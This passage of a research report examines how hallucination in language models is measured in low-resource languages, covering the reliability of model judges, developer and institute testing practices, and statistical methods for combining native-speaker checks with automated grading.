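Three of the eight studies with no direct check graded answers in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as the only grader of Nepali text and cited earlier work on that model's language coverage. Another used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba, and treated its preferences as correct. The third had three commercial models grade answers in Yoruba.

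Some researchers also check a judge in English and then use it in other languages. One team built a judge of dialogue for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Another had GPT-4 grade Arabic answers because it had agreed well with people in English. Checking in English is convenient because graded answers already exist, but the judge is also least likely to fail in English.

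Twelve of the survey's studies from 2024 compared their judges with human or gold labels. Nine did so in every language they covered, and only one did so in English alone. These records seem to support a narrower claim than the survey's conclusion that validation is still mostly in English only. The larger problem is probably the studies that made no comparison at all.

### Grades that are too high

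GPT-4 gave top marks too readily in an early test of its ability to judge multilingual text. In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) had three people and GPT-4 rate more than 7,300 texts that GPT-4 had written in nine languages. The raters scored each text from 0 to 2 on how natural it sounded, its quality and how well it followed instructions, and marked whether it contained hallucinations or offensive content.

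GPT-4 gave a 2 in most cases, including many where people disagreed or gave lower scores. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, people disagreed in 26% of cases, and GPT-4 almost never scored those cases below 2. The results for Japanese and Czech were similar.

GPT-4's agreement with people on hallucinations was high, at 0.96 out of 1, but this is little evidence of whether it could find errors, because people gave most of the texts good ratings. If 95 of 100 texts contain no hallucination, a judge that approves everything agrees with people on those 95 and catches none of the five texts with hallucinations. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the agreement comes from GPT-4's tendency to give high scores.

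Hada and colleagues also shuffled a tenth of the words in some texts to see whether GPT-4 would lower its score for naturalness. GPT-4 never lowered the score for Chinese or Japanese texts written from a short prompt. They suggest that flexible word order might explain this. That explanation is more plausible for Japanese than for Chinese, which relies on word order for much of its grammar.

None of the nine languages is low-resource, and GPT-4 is now old. More recent results from smaller languages are less uniform. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The table gives average scores for three models that wrote Bashkir text.

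| Criterion and model | Model judges | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Grammar, GPT-2 medium | 2.13 | 1.16 |
| Language, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Language, GPT-2 base | 2.66 | 2.33 |

The judges scored the weaker model far too high on grammar. On the language criterion, they scored the better model far too low and ranked it below one that native speakers thought much worse. So the judges couldn't tell good Bashkir text from bad, and lowering all their scores by a fixed amount wouldn't have fixed that.

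In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 and native speakers of ten African languages scored 100 sample answers from a language tutor. GPT-5.2 mostly gave lower scores than the native speakers, particularly for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy. This suggests that inflated scores aren't inevitable, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 finds more errors, because a judge can also lower its average by marking down good answers. GPT-5.2 seems to be the newest judge that anyone has compared with native speakers across several small languages, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

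### Ten Indian languages

Watts and colleagues made a more demanding comparison than the 2023 study, using answers from 30 models of very different quality. For each of ten Indian languages, native speakers wrote five questions about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. One Telugu question was why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. Three native speakers and GPT-4 then judged the answers in pairs and one at a time.

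The table gives Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters.

| Questions | Pairs, among people | Pairs, people and GPT-4 | Single answers, among people | Single answers, people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Local culture | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

When judging pairs of answers about health and finance, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with one another. This comparison probably overstates GPT-4's agreement slightly, because the researchers compared it with the combined judgment of three people, which is more consistent than one person's. When judging single answers about local culture, GPT-4 agreed with people only about half as much as they agreed with one another.

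GPT-4's agreement with people on single answers was particularly low in Bengali and Odia. When the models were ranked by score, GPT-4's ranking also matched the human ranking less closely in these two languages. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.43 for Bengali, 0.53 for Odia and 0.91 for Telugu. Telugu is in resource class 1 and Bengali in class 3, so the classes wouldn't have predicted where GPT-4 could be trusted as a judge. Each ranking covers only 14 or 15 models, so some of these differences may be noise.

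Watts and colleagues found that when people saw hallucinations in both answers of a pair, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. Picking one isn't necessarily a mistake, since one false answer can be worse than another. But GPT-4 also missed hallucinations when it graded answers one at a time, and was easily misled by confident false statements.

Part of this difference may be because the human graders searched the web to check for hallucinations, while GPT-4 apparently worked from memory. A current model with a search tool might grade answers about health and finance much better, but it would gain less on customs that nobody has written about online.

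A study of Igbo, a Nigerian language with about 30 million speakers, suggests that answers about culture remain hard to grade. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 59 open questions on topics such as kinship, funerals and proverbs. Native speakers scored 1,415 answers. Automated judges agreed with them about the quality of the language but not about whether the answers were true to Igbo culture. Such a judge could give good marks to a fluent description of a custom that doesn't exist.

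### The same answer in 25 languages

A judge should give the same verdict on the same answer in any language. Fu and Liu tested this with five models and five sets of translated material, covering 25 languages in total. The judges graded only the correct answers that came with the material, so every verdict of "incorrect" was a mistake.

They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa and treated each language as if it were a separate rater:

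$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P<sub>o</sub>* is how often the verdicts in two languages match, averaged over all pairs of languages, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would match by chance. Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values in their main table average 0.21, and those for GPT-4o, the most consistent judge, average 0.29.

The formula for kappa shows that the judges' verdicts usually matched from one language to another, even when kappa was low. On reading-comprehension questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers and had a kappa of 0.14. At that acceptance rate, two verdicts would match 95.5% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.14 means that they actually matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, for summaries, but it rejected about a third of them and its verdicts matched only 79% of the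 time.

Even so, the study found that when Llama-3.3-70B graded maths solutions, its verdicts in Telugu agreed with its verdicts in English no better than chance (Cohen's kappa 0.002). Consistency was generally better in European languages than in low-resource ones, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it. Because all the answers were correct, the study couldn't test how often a judge accepts a false one, which matters more for finding hallucinations.

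The wording of the instructions can also change the grades. Mehrabi and colleagues tested nine instruction styles on four open judges from 2024 and 2025 in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource African languages. Most of the texts were human-written references, which should get high scores. Translating the instructions from English into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. One drop in Yoruba reached 2.16 points. Gemma's increase was partly a correction, because its scores with plain English instructions were unusually low. Still, anyone comparing two published scores for a small language needs to know which judge and which instructions produced them.

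A judge can also be consistently wrong. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked passages in AI-written stories in five African languages, including Hausa. Its Hausa markings were similar across repeated runs (0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they rarely matched the passages people had marked (0.08 for exact matches and 0.20 with credit for partial overlap). Markings varied more between people than between the judge's runs, so part of the mismatch may come from an unclear task.

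### When the judge has learned the same falsehood

A judge without a reference answer can't recognize an error that it would make itself. If a model answers that Iceland's parliament first met in 1262, and the judge has learned the same wrong year, perhaps from the same web page, the judge won't catch the mistake.

| The judge | Verdict on "1262" | Verdict on "930" |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned 930 | Correctly rejects it | Correctly accepts it |
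| Has learned 1262 | Wrongly accepts it | Wrongly rejects it |
| Has learned 1262 but follows a reference that says 930 | Correctly rejects it | Correctly accepts it |

In the second case, the judge marks the error as correct and also penalizes a better model for giving the right year. Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 answers are false, and that 25 of those 40 repeat errors the judge has also learned. Even if the judge grades everything else perfectly, it reports a hallucination rate of 15% instead of 40%.

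Running the same judge again won't help, and adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three judges independently misses 30% of false answers, a majority vote misses about 22%. But if all three have learned the same false answer, such as 1262, they will accept it every time. Fu and Liu found that a vote among three open models was more consistent across languages than the least consistent of the three on four of five tasks, but more consistent than the most consistent one on only two.

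Shared errors are probably more common in small languages. Fewer models can write these languages, so the tested model and the judge are more likely to be related or identical. Models from different companies may also have learned about a local subject from the same few pages. For a question of worldwide interest, by contrast, a judge has usually been trained on many independent texts that give the right answer.

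There is some evidence that judges favour their own output. When GPT-4 ranked the models in the Indian study, it placed itself 1.4 positions higher on average than people did. The gap could reflect shared errors or a preference for its own style. No published study seems to have counted how often a judge working in a small language accepts an error because it has learned the same falsehood.

### What a judge can still do

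Grading is much easier with a good reference answer, because the judge then mainly has to compare two texts. The Icelandic grader described earlier had a reference for every question, and its grades agreed closely with people's (kappas of 0.75 to 0.91). But someone has to supply the references, and the 2026 survey cites research in which judges ignored them and relied on what they had learned. For answers as short as a year, a simple program that searches for the correct one, such as "930", may be safer.

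Native speakers in the Indian study had kappas of only about 0.5 with one another, so it would be unfair to expect a judge to agree perfectly with people. A better test is whether the judge agrees with a native speaker about as well as a second native speaker would. By that standard, GPT-4 nearly passed when it compared answers about health and finance, and clearly failed when it graded single answers about culture. However, people's disagreements partly cancel out as more of them grade the same answers, while a judge that has learned a false date will make the same mistake no matter how many answers it grades.

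Judges may be more useful for comparing models than for finding particular errors. In the Indian study, rankings from GPT-4's pairwise comparisons were fairly close to the human rankings, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.76. A small team choosing among 14 models could use a judge to drop the weakest and have native speakers read the answers from the rest.

That plan could go badly wrong in a language where nobody has tested the judge. In the Bashkir study, model judges that compared answers in pairs ranked the models in the opposite order to native speakers, so a team relying on them would have kept the worst models and discarded the best. The cause is uncertain, but the study didn't control for answer length, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Native speakers could have discovered the problem by comparing a modest number of answers themselves, and a team can also use such comparisons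 to correct a judge's scores.

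## Who tests smaller languages now, and how?

Developers, government institutes, broadcasters and volunteers test language models in languages other than English, but little of their published work measures hallucination in low-resource languages. Developers mostly report scores on multiple-choice questions, many translated from English. Independent testers more often have speakers of the language read the answers, but their largest studies either cover mainly bigger languages or test something other than factual accuracy.

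### What developers publish

Developers usually release a major model with a system card or model card, a document that describes how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a hallucination test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error in these conversations and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did better on both measures than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

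The second measure shows whether a known error persists in the next model, which ordinary accuracy tests don't. If an Icelandic user had flagged "1262" as the wrong year for the parliament's first meeting, OpenAI could check whether Astra still gives it. But OpenAI doesn't name the languages of the conversations, and a collection built from users' flags probably contains very few conversations in small languages.

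In the invented example near the start, users sent 200 reports in a large language for every one in a small language. At that ratio, a test set of 1,000 flagged conversations would include about five in the small language. Suppose the new model cuts the error rate in the other 995 from 60% to 30% but makes no progress in those five. The overall rate still falls to about 30%, and nobody could tell from it that the error rate in the small language hadn't improved.

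OpenAI also warns that these cases are especially prone to hallucination, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. These rates can't serve as a general hallucination rate, even in English.

OpenAI used the same kind of test for later releases. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, each list only this test under hallucinations. In the Astra card, none of the nine sections on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment has a heading on languages. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, does include some that aren't in English, but the card gives a single score for all the conversations.

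OpenAI's older card for GPT-4o, from 2024, has more on low-resource languages. OpenAI worked with outside researchers and "language facilitators" on tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, and found that the performance gap with English had narrowed. One test was a translation of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. This test comes close to measuring hallucination, but it covers only falsehoods already well known in English. The researchers also worked with fluent speakers of Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba to write new reading-comprehension questions.

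### Translated exams and averages

MMMLU is probably the most commonly reported multilingual test. It is a translation of an English multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. According to LLM Stats' *MMMLU*, OpenAI released it in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, using professional translators. Anthropic has used the same translations in its documentation to report each language's score as a percentage of the English score.

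From these scores, a Yoruba speaker can see how much worse a model does in Yoruba than in English on the same questions. But the exam is multiple-choice, so it can't show whether a model invents answers, and it includes subjects such as American law and history that have little to do with Nigeria.

In November 2025, Google reported Gemini 3 Pro's results on MMMLU and on Global PIQA, the common-sense test described earlier. Gemini scored about 93% on Global PIQA, but an average can hide failures in individual languages. A model that scored 97% in 90 languages and 57% in ten others would also average 93%. Each question has two options, so the model would be doing little better than guessing in those ten languages.

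Anthropic has also compared languages using real conversations. The Indian Express' *Claude is warmer in Hindi, more rigorous in English* describes a July 2026 study of 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in the 20 most-used languages on Anthropic's platform. Software labelled the values that Claude expressed, such as warmth or rigour. The study did not check whether Claude's statements were true, and it left out most small languages because it covered only the most used. But it shows that a developer can compare languages after release, with about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language. Detecting a false date would be harder than detecting a warm tone, because the software would need the correct date for comparison.

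In the table, "not done" means that the test wasn't designed to measure hallucination. "Not reported" means that the developer doesn't say either way.

| Test | Languages | Source of the questions | Hallucination outside English | Speakers' role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o's African-language tests | Five African languages | Translated and newly written | Partly, through TruthfulQA | Helped develop the tests |
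| OpenAI, errors flagged by users | Not reported | ChatGPT conversations | Not reported | Not reported |
| MMMLU | 14 | Professional translation | Not done | Translated the questions |
| Global PIQA, as used by Google | More than 100 | Written by researchers from many countries | Not done | Wrote the questions |
| Anthropic, study of values | 20 | Claude conversations | Not done | Not reported |

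### The safety institutes' joint exercise

In early 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that evaluate AI models, jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. At least one of these, Telugu, is low-resource (class 1). Singapore's institute led the work and published it as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

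The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and checked whether the models gave harmful help, for example with crimes or invading someone's privacy. Both people and a model judge graded the answers. The judge's reliability compared with human reviewers varied, and the institutes thought both needed clearer instructions.

Grading answers to harmful requests is easier than finding hallucinations, because a judge can recognize instructions for fraud in Telugu without knowing any facts about Telugu culture. A judge that agreed with human graders on every answer to a harmful request could therefore still miss most false answers.

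Each combination of language and harm type also had few prompts, about 120 if they were divided evenly among ten languages and five types of harm. With that many prompts, a share near 50% would be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, so only large differences between two languages would be clear.

The network's next joint exercise, later in 2025, again used several languages but this time tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Neither exercise measured factual hallucination.

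### News answers in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger test of factual answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and graded about 2,700 answers. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.

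That figure covers more than hallucination, because journalists also graded how well an answer cited its sources, separated fact from opinion and gave context. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading citations, affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, which is closer to a hallucination rate but includes outdated claims as well as invented details. For example, some answers still named Francis as pope after his death.

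Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. The study covered Czech, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, Georgian, German, Italian, Lithuanian, Norwegian, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish and Ukrainian. The EBU said the failures occurred across languages and countries.

The study is good evidence that such errors are common outside English, because the graders were professional journalists who knew both the language and the news. It is much weaker evidence about low-resource languages. Most of the 14 languages have plenty of text, and even Georgian and Lithuanian, the two with the fewest speakers, each have a public broadcaster whose daily news an assistant can search. By contrast, few news organizations, if any, publish daily in Dahalo or Warlpiri.

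Results for single languages are also hard to compare. The broadcasters shared a set of 30 core questions, so a language with one broadcaster contributed about 120 answers, or 30 for each assistant. If 45% of answers are faulty, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way for 120 answers and about 18 for 30. Each newsroom graded its own set of answers, so strict grading could make a language look worse. Two newsrooms that share a language could grade the same answers to separate the strictness of the grading from the quality of the answers.

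### Questions about Kosovo

Testers can study a small country without testing its language. Mehmeti (2026), in *When chatbots become 'answer engines'*, describes a 2025 study she led in Kosovo, where most people speak Albanian. Her team at Action for Democratic Society wrote 100 questions, mainly on Kosovo, the Western Balkans and disputed territories elsewhere. They put these to ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the Russian chatbot Alice. They asked each question in a new chat so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The team then checked the facts, measured how similar the answers were and interviewed experts.

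Most answers were broadly accurate. ChatGPT and DeepSeek did best, although both produced some inaccuracies and hallucinations. Alice refused to answer most often and was the least accurate on politically sensitive subjects.

ChatGPT and DeepSeek also often worded their answers very similarly, but since models can share errors, that doesn't confirm that the answers were right.

In a second test, the team asked the same three questions in English from six Western Balkan countries. ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave fairly stable answers, but Alice answered in Russian in some countries, refused in others and sometimes mixed languages within a reply. So the user's location can affect the answer, though with only three questions it's hard to say how often.

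Mehmeti doesn't clearly state which language the 100 main questions were in, so the results can't show whether the chatbots hallucinate more in Albanian or Serbian than in English. Asking the same questions in all three languages would show this fairly directly, because the team already has the correct answers.

### Forty volunteers in Iceland

Iceland's work with OpenAI began as training and only later included tests. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, published in March 2023, describes how Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, chief executive of Miðeind, gathered 40 volunteers to teach GPT-4 Icelandic grammar and culture.

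A volunteer gave GPT-4 a prompt, chose the best of its four answers, and edited it into an ideal one. OpenAI used the results to train the model further, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI claims that as few as 100 examples can have an effect. Þorsteinsson's team had earlier trained GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results.

Seeing four answers at once can help a volunteer notice an error. Suppose the model gives 1262 as the year of the first parliament 40% of the time, at random, and the right year otherwise. All four answers will be wrong only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, they will either all be right or disagree, and disagreement can alert the volunteer. But as with sampling detectors, the volunteer gets no warning if the model gives 1262 every time.

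One published example shows how editing can improve the language without testing the facts. GPT-4 was asked whether Icelandic babies commonly nap outdoors in prams. Its answer was yes, especially in spring and summer, but it contained several grammatical mistakes. The corrected version fixes the grammar and spelling and keeps every claim. If any claim were false, the edit would have made it more convincing.

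The project also didn't produce an error rate. OpenAI gives examples instead of scores from before and after the training. When asked for Donald Duck's Icelandic name, GPT-3 made one up, an early version of ChatGPT answered that it was the same as in English, and GPT-4 correctly answered "Andrés Önd". But these are different models, so the improvement could come entirely from better general training rather than the volunteers' work. OpenAI acknowledged that the model still needed improvement after one round of that work.

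### IndQA and African research groups

OpenAI published IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions on Indian culture, in November 2025. It worked with 261 experts, who wrote the questions directly in ten Indian languages, English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The experts also listed what a good answer to each question should contain, and a model judge grades answers against that list.

IndQA scores look low, with about 35% for GPT-5 at launch, partly because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest earlier models had failed. For example, if those models fail 40 of 100 ordinary questions, and a new model correctly answers 14 of those 40 and 58 of the other 60, it scores 35% on the hard questions but 72% on the full set. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across languages, because each language has different questions.

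A new model can get questions wrong that an older one got right, as the further-trained Swedish model did with 92 answers. IndQA would probably miss such losses because it leaves out most questions that the older models could answer. OpenAI could catch them by keeping a random sample of the easy questions.

In Africa, much of the testing comes from communities such as Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. David Adelani, who described the mistranslated Yoruba greeting, led *IrokoBench* (2024), a set of exam questions, maths problems and reasoning tasks that people translated into 17 African languages. Models did much worse in these languages than in English. The tests are public and cover languages that MMMLU leaves out, such as Ewe, Lingala and Wolof.

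*IrokoBench* has the same limits as other translated tests, so its Wolof version contains few facts about Senegal. But translating a few hundred existing questions may be the only practical way for a community with few translators to get comparable scores.

### Who pays and who keeps the results

| Work | Who pays | Who holds the results | Testing after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes' exercise | Governments | The institutes, which published a report | Both models were already public |
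| EBU and BBC study | Public broadcasters | The EBU and the BBC, which published a report | The assistants were already public |
| Kosovo study | Not named by Mehmeti | Action for Democratic Society, which published a report | The chatbots were already public |
| Icelandic volunteers | The volunteers gave their time | Ownership of the edited answers not reported | Miðeind's separate leaderboard tests newer models |
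| IndQA | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI can run it on new models |
| *IrokoBench* | Research funders | Anyone can download the tests | Anyone can run them on new models |

Who owns a test affects what outsiders can learn later. If a future model did worse in Odia on IndQA, OpenAI would be the first to know and could choose whether to publish the score. With a public test, an Ewe-speaking researcher can test the new model without asking the developer. As with BertaQA, though, developers can also train on public questions.

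Testing public chatbots produces answers close to what users receive, including the effects of any web search or company settings. But the results go out of date quickly because companies replace these products between studies. The EBU and BBC work followed a BBC study of English answers from earlier in 2025, which allows some comparison over time. In the smallest languages, a test is more likely to be a one-off project by a single team, and nobody checks later models once the funding or volunteers run out.

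## How should multilingual evaluation be done?

To measure how often a model hallucinates in a low-resource language, a team should have native speakers check a random sample of the model's answers in that language. It should publish the result for that language separately, with a margin of error. Model judges and detectors can extend the check to more answers, but only if the team has tested them in the same language. A useful first check takes one person about 25 hours.

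### What a few hundred checks can show

Suppose a native speaker checks 300 random answers and finds no false ones. If 1% of the model's answers were false, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. This gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* answers with no false ones is 3/*n*, which gives 3% for 100 answers and 0.3% for 1,000. Checking 300 answers would take 25 hours at five minutes each, the same estimate per answer as in the Indian study of model judges.

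The upper limit on the rate of false answers depends on how many of them the checker detects. If it detects only 80%, a limit of 1% rises to 1.25%. The limit also applies only to the kind of question sampled, so finding no false answers about school history gives no information about answers on children's medicines.

Most models will give some false answers in the sample. If 12 of 100 answers are false, the true rate is probably between 7% and 20%. This range is the Wilson interval, a standard formula that Arawjo (2026) recommends for yes-or-no results from small samples in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Many researchers instead use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the original results. In Arawjo's simulations with fewer than 100 items, most versions of the bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow.

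A small audit will also miss most rare errors. If a model gives a particular false answer once in 10,000 responses, 500 checks have about a 5% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 checks, or 2,500 hours at five minutes each, so finding such errors still depends on reports from users.

### Reporting each language separately

Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. A useful report needs to include, for each language, at least the number of answers checked, the results for each of the three possible outcomes, and the margin of error.

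| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 240 | 150 |
| False | 45 | 60 |
| Abstained | 15 | 90 |
| False, share of all questions | 15% (11% to 20%) | 20% (16% to 25%) |
| False, share of attempted answers | 16% (12% to 20%) | 29% (23% to 35%) |

When the model answers, it is wrong almost twice as often in language B as in language A. The two languages look similar when all questions are counted, so a reader needs to know how often the model abstained in each one to see the difference.

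A team that wants a single score can give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*c* for a false answer. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% for *c* = 1 and 75% for *c* = 3. A higher penalty makes sense where users can't easily check answers, but people will disagree about how high, so the team should also publish the counts of all three outcomes. It should decide in advance how to classify a reply such as "perhaps 1262, but I'm not certain".

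Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs wants developers to report a standard score that depends on both the average across languages and the variation between them. It doesn't give a formula. One simple version subtracts the standard deviation from the average. A model that scores 80 in all ten languages would get 80, while one that scores 90 in eight languages and 40 in two also averages 80 but would get 60. This would reward consistent performance, but speakers of the two weak languages would still need the separate results to know that the model does poorly in theirs.

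### Questions from the language community

Every test should include questions about local topics that native speakers wrote in their own language, because translated questions mostly measure knowledge that is also available in English. The ministry considers translated tests useful for comparing languages, and a team can include both kinds of question. If the team also asks every question in English, it can distinguish a model's weak command of the language from a lack of local knowledge, as the Basque test did.

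Writing good local questions is slow. If finding a source and agreeing on an answer takes 15 minutes, 100 questions take another 25 hours. Some questions also have more than one defensible answer. The ministry's example is "Who discovered America?", which a model might answer with Leifur Eiríksson in Icelandic and Christopher Columbus in English. An answer key that lists only one would count a reasonable answer as a hallucination.

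Native speakers can also disagree because they come from different regions or don't know a dialect. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, a survey of 33 studies, therefore recommends that researchers document whom their evaluators represent and how well those evaluators know the language and the subject.

### Correcting a model judge with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine many cheap verdicts from a model judge with a few human ones. The judge grades all the answers, and people grade a random sample of them. The difference between the judge and the people on that sample shows how far off the judge is, and the team corrects the judge's overall rate by that amount:

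$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{judge's rate on all answers} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - j_i)$$

For each of the *n* answers that people checked, *h<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if people marked it wrong and 0 otherwise, and *j<sub>i</sub>* is the same for the judge.

Suppose the judge marks 12% of 5,000 answers wrong, and native speakers check 200 of them.

| | Judge: wrong | Judge: not wrong | Total |
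|---|---|---|---|
| People: wrong | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| People: not wrong | 4 | 152 | 156 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

In this sample, people mark 22% of the answers wrong and the judge marks 10%, so the judge's rate is 12 points too low. Adding those 12 points to the judge's rate of 12% on all the answers gives a corrected rate of 24%.

The uncertainty has two sources, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain:

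$$\text{variance} = \frac{\text{Var}(j)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h - j)}{n}$$

The first term is 0.12 × 0.88 / 5,000, or about 0.00002. It is small because *N*, the number of answers the judge graded, is 5,000. In the second term, *h* − *j* is 1 for 28 answers, −1 for 4 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is about 0.146. Dividing by 200 gives 0.00073. The square root of the two terms' sum is 0.027, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 5.4 points.

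The human sample alone would have given an estimate of 22%, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. So 5,000 verdicts from this judge reduce the uncertainty about as much as 29 more human checks would. Having it grade 50,000 answers would hardly reduce it further, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small sample of 200 human-checked answers.

Dorner and colleagues refine the correction so that a weak judge counts for less. They take a weighted average of the corrected rate and the human-only rate, choosing the weight that minimizes the variance. In this example the corrected rate gets a weight of about 0.62, and the resulting estimate is 23.2% with a margin of 5.1 points, which is as precise as about 253 human checks.

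The 30-language study instead corrected its detector's flagged share by multiplying it by precision and dividing by recall. With this judge's precision of 80% and recall of 36%, that method would give 26.4%. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require precision and recall to carry over from a separate test set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the basic form of prediction-powered inference is unbiased for any sample size. The method's main advantage in small languages is that the human labels come from the answers the team wants to measure instead of from planted errors.

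### Conditions for the correction

People must check a random sample of the answers. If they choose answers that look suspicious, they will probably find more of the judge's mistakes than a random sample would contain, and the correction will be too large. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind assumes a fixed sampling scheme, although newer methods use earlier results to help choose what people check next. A small team can more easily keep its random sample separate and list suspicious answers found elsewhere as individual errors.

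The team also has to adjust the judge's instructions using answers outside the 200. If it rewrites them after seeing the judge's mistakes on the 200, the judge will look better on those than on the other 4,800. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each group being compared and treats 15 as the minimum. In a multilingual test, each combination of language and model is a separate group, so testing five models in ten languages requires at least 1,500 labels to meet the recommendation.

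Perfect agreement on a small sample doesn't prove that the judge is perfect, but the formula would then estimate its error rate as zero. Arawjo's makeshift remedy is to add two invented answers to the sample, one that the judge wrongly rejects and one that it wrongly accepts, and to disclose them.

### When a judge is worth using

Arawjo's formula estimates how many human checks the combination is worth:

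$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Arawjo recommends aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and discarding a judge below 0.2. At 0.4, the human labels are as useful as about one and a half times as many labels without the judge. The two thresholds correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. The judge in the example is barely usable, with a squared correlation of 0.22 and a kappa of 0.42.

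The judge and the people agree on 168 of the 200 answers, or 84%. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with this level of agreement can still score a model up to 16 points too high or too low, and that its bias can differ from model to model. Without further information, it can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 32 points.

The bias can also differ between languages. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are false in both German and Icelandic, but the judge catches 90% of the false answers in German and only 40% in Icelandic. Assuming no false alarms, the judge will report error rates of 18% and 8%, so the model will seem better in Icelandic. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to false findings about 37% of the time, instead of the 5% the statistical test should have allowed.

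A weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a team uses its answers as the answer key. Model A gets the same 70 right and 10 more, while model B gets the same 70 right and 20 more. Two wrong answers to the same yes-or-no question always match, so A also matches the key on the 20 questions it gets wrong, and B on the 10 it gets wrong. A therefore scores 90 and B scores 80, although B answered more questions correctly.

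Dorner and colleagues also prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the reduction was larger only when strong models judged much weaker ones. In a small language, the best available judge may be the model under test. Giving the judge an answer key should help because it can then be more accurate than the model, even if it knows no more about the subject.

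The survey found two papers that avoided model judges and used objective measures instead, one because judges favour their own output and the other because judges are unreliable in low-resource languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* argues for validating the judge and its instructions in each of these languages rather than excluding them. That seems right where native speakers can check a sample, since their checks alone can be used to estimate the hallucination rate if the judge proves useless. If nobody can check any answers, there is no way to correct the judge, and its scores shouldn't count as evidence of a hallucination rate.

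Cultural questions are harder to grade automatically. Arawjo advises grading everything by hand unless people would agree substantially with one another (a kappa of about 0.6). Native speakers in the Indian study had kappas of about 0.5 on local culture, so by that standard an automated judge wasn't suitable for those questions.

### Testing a detector in each language

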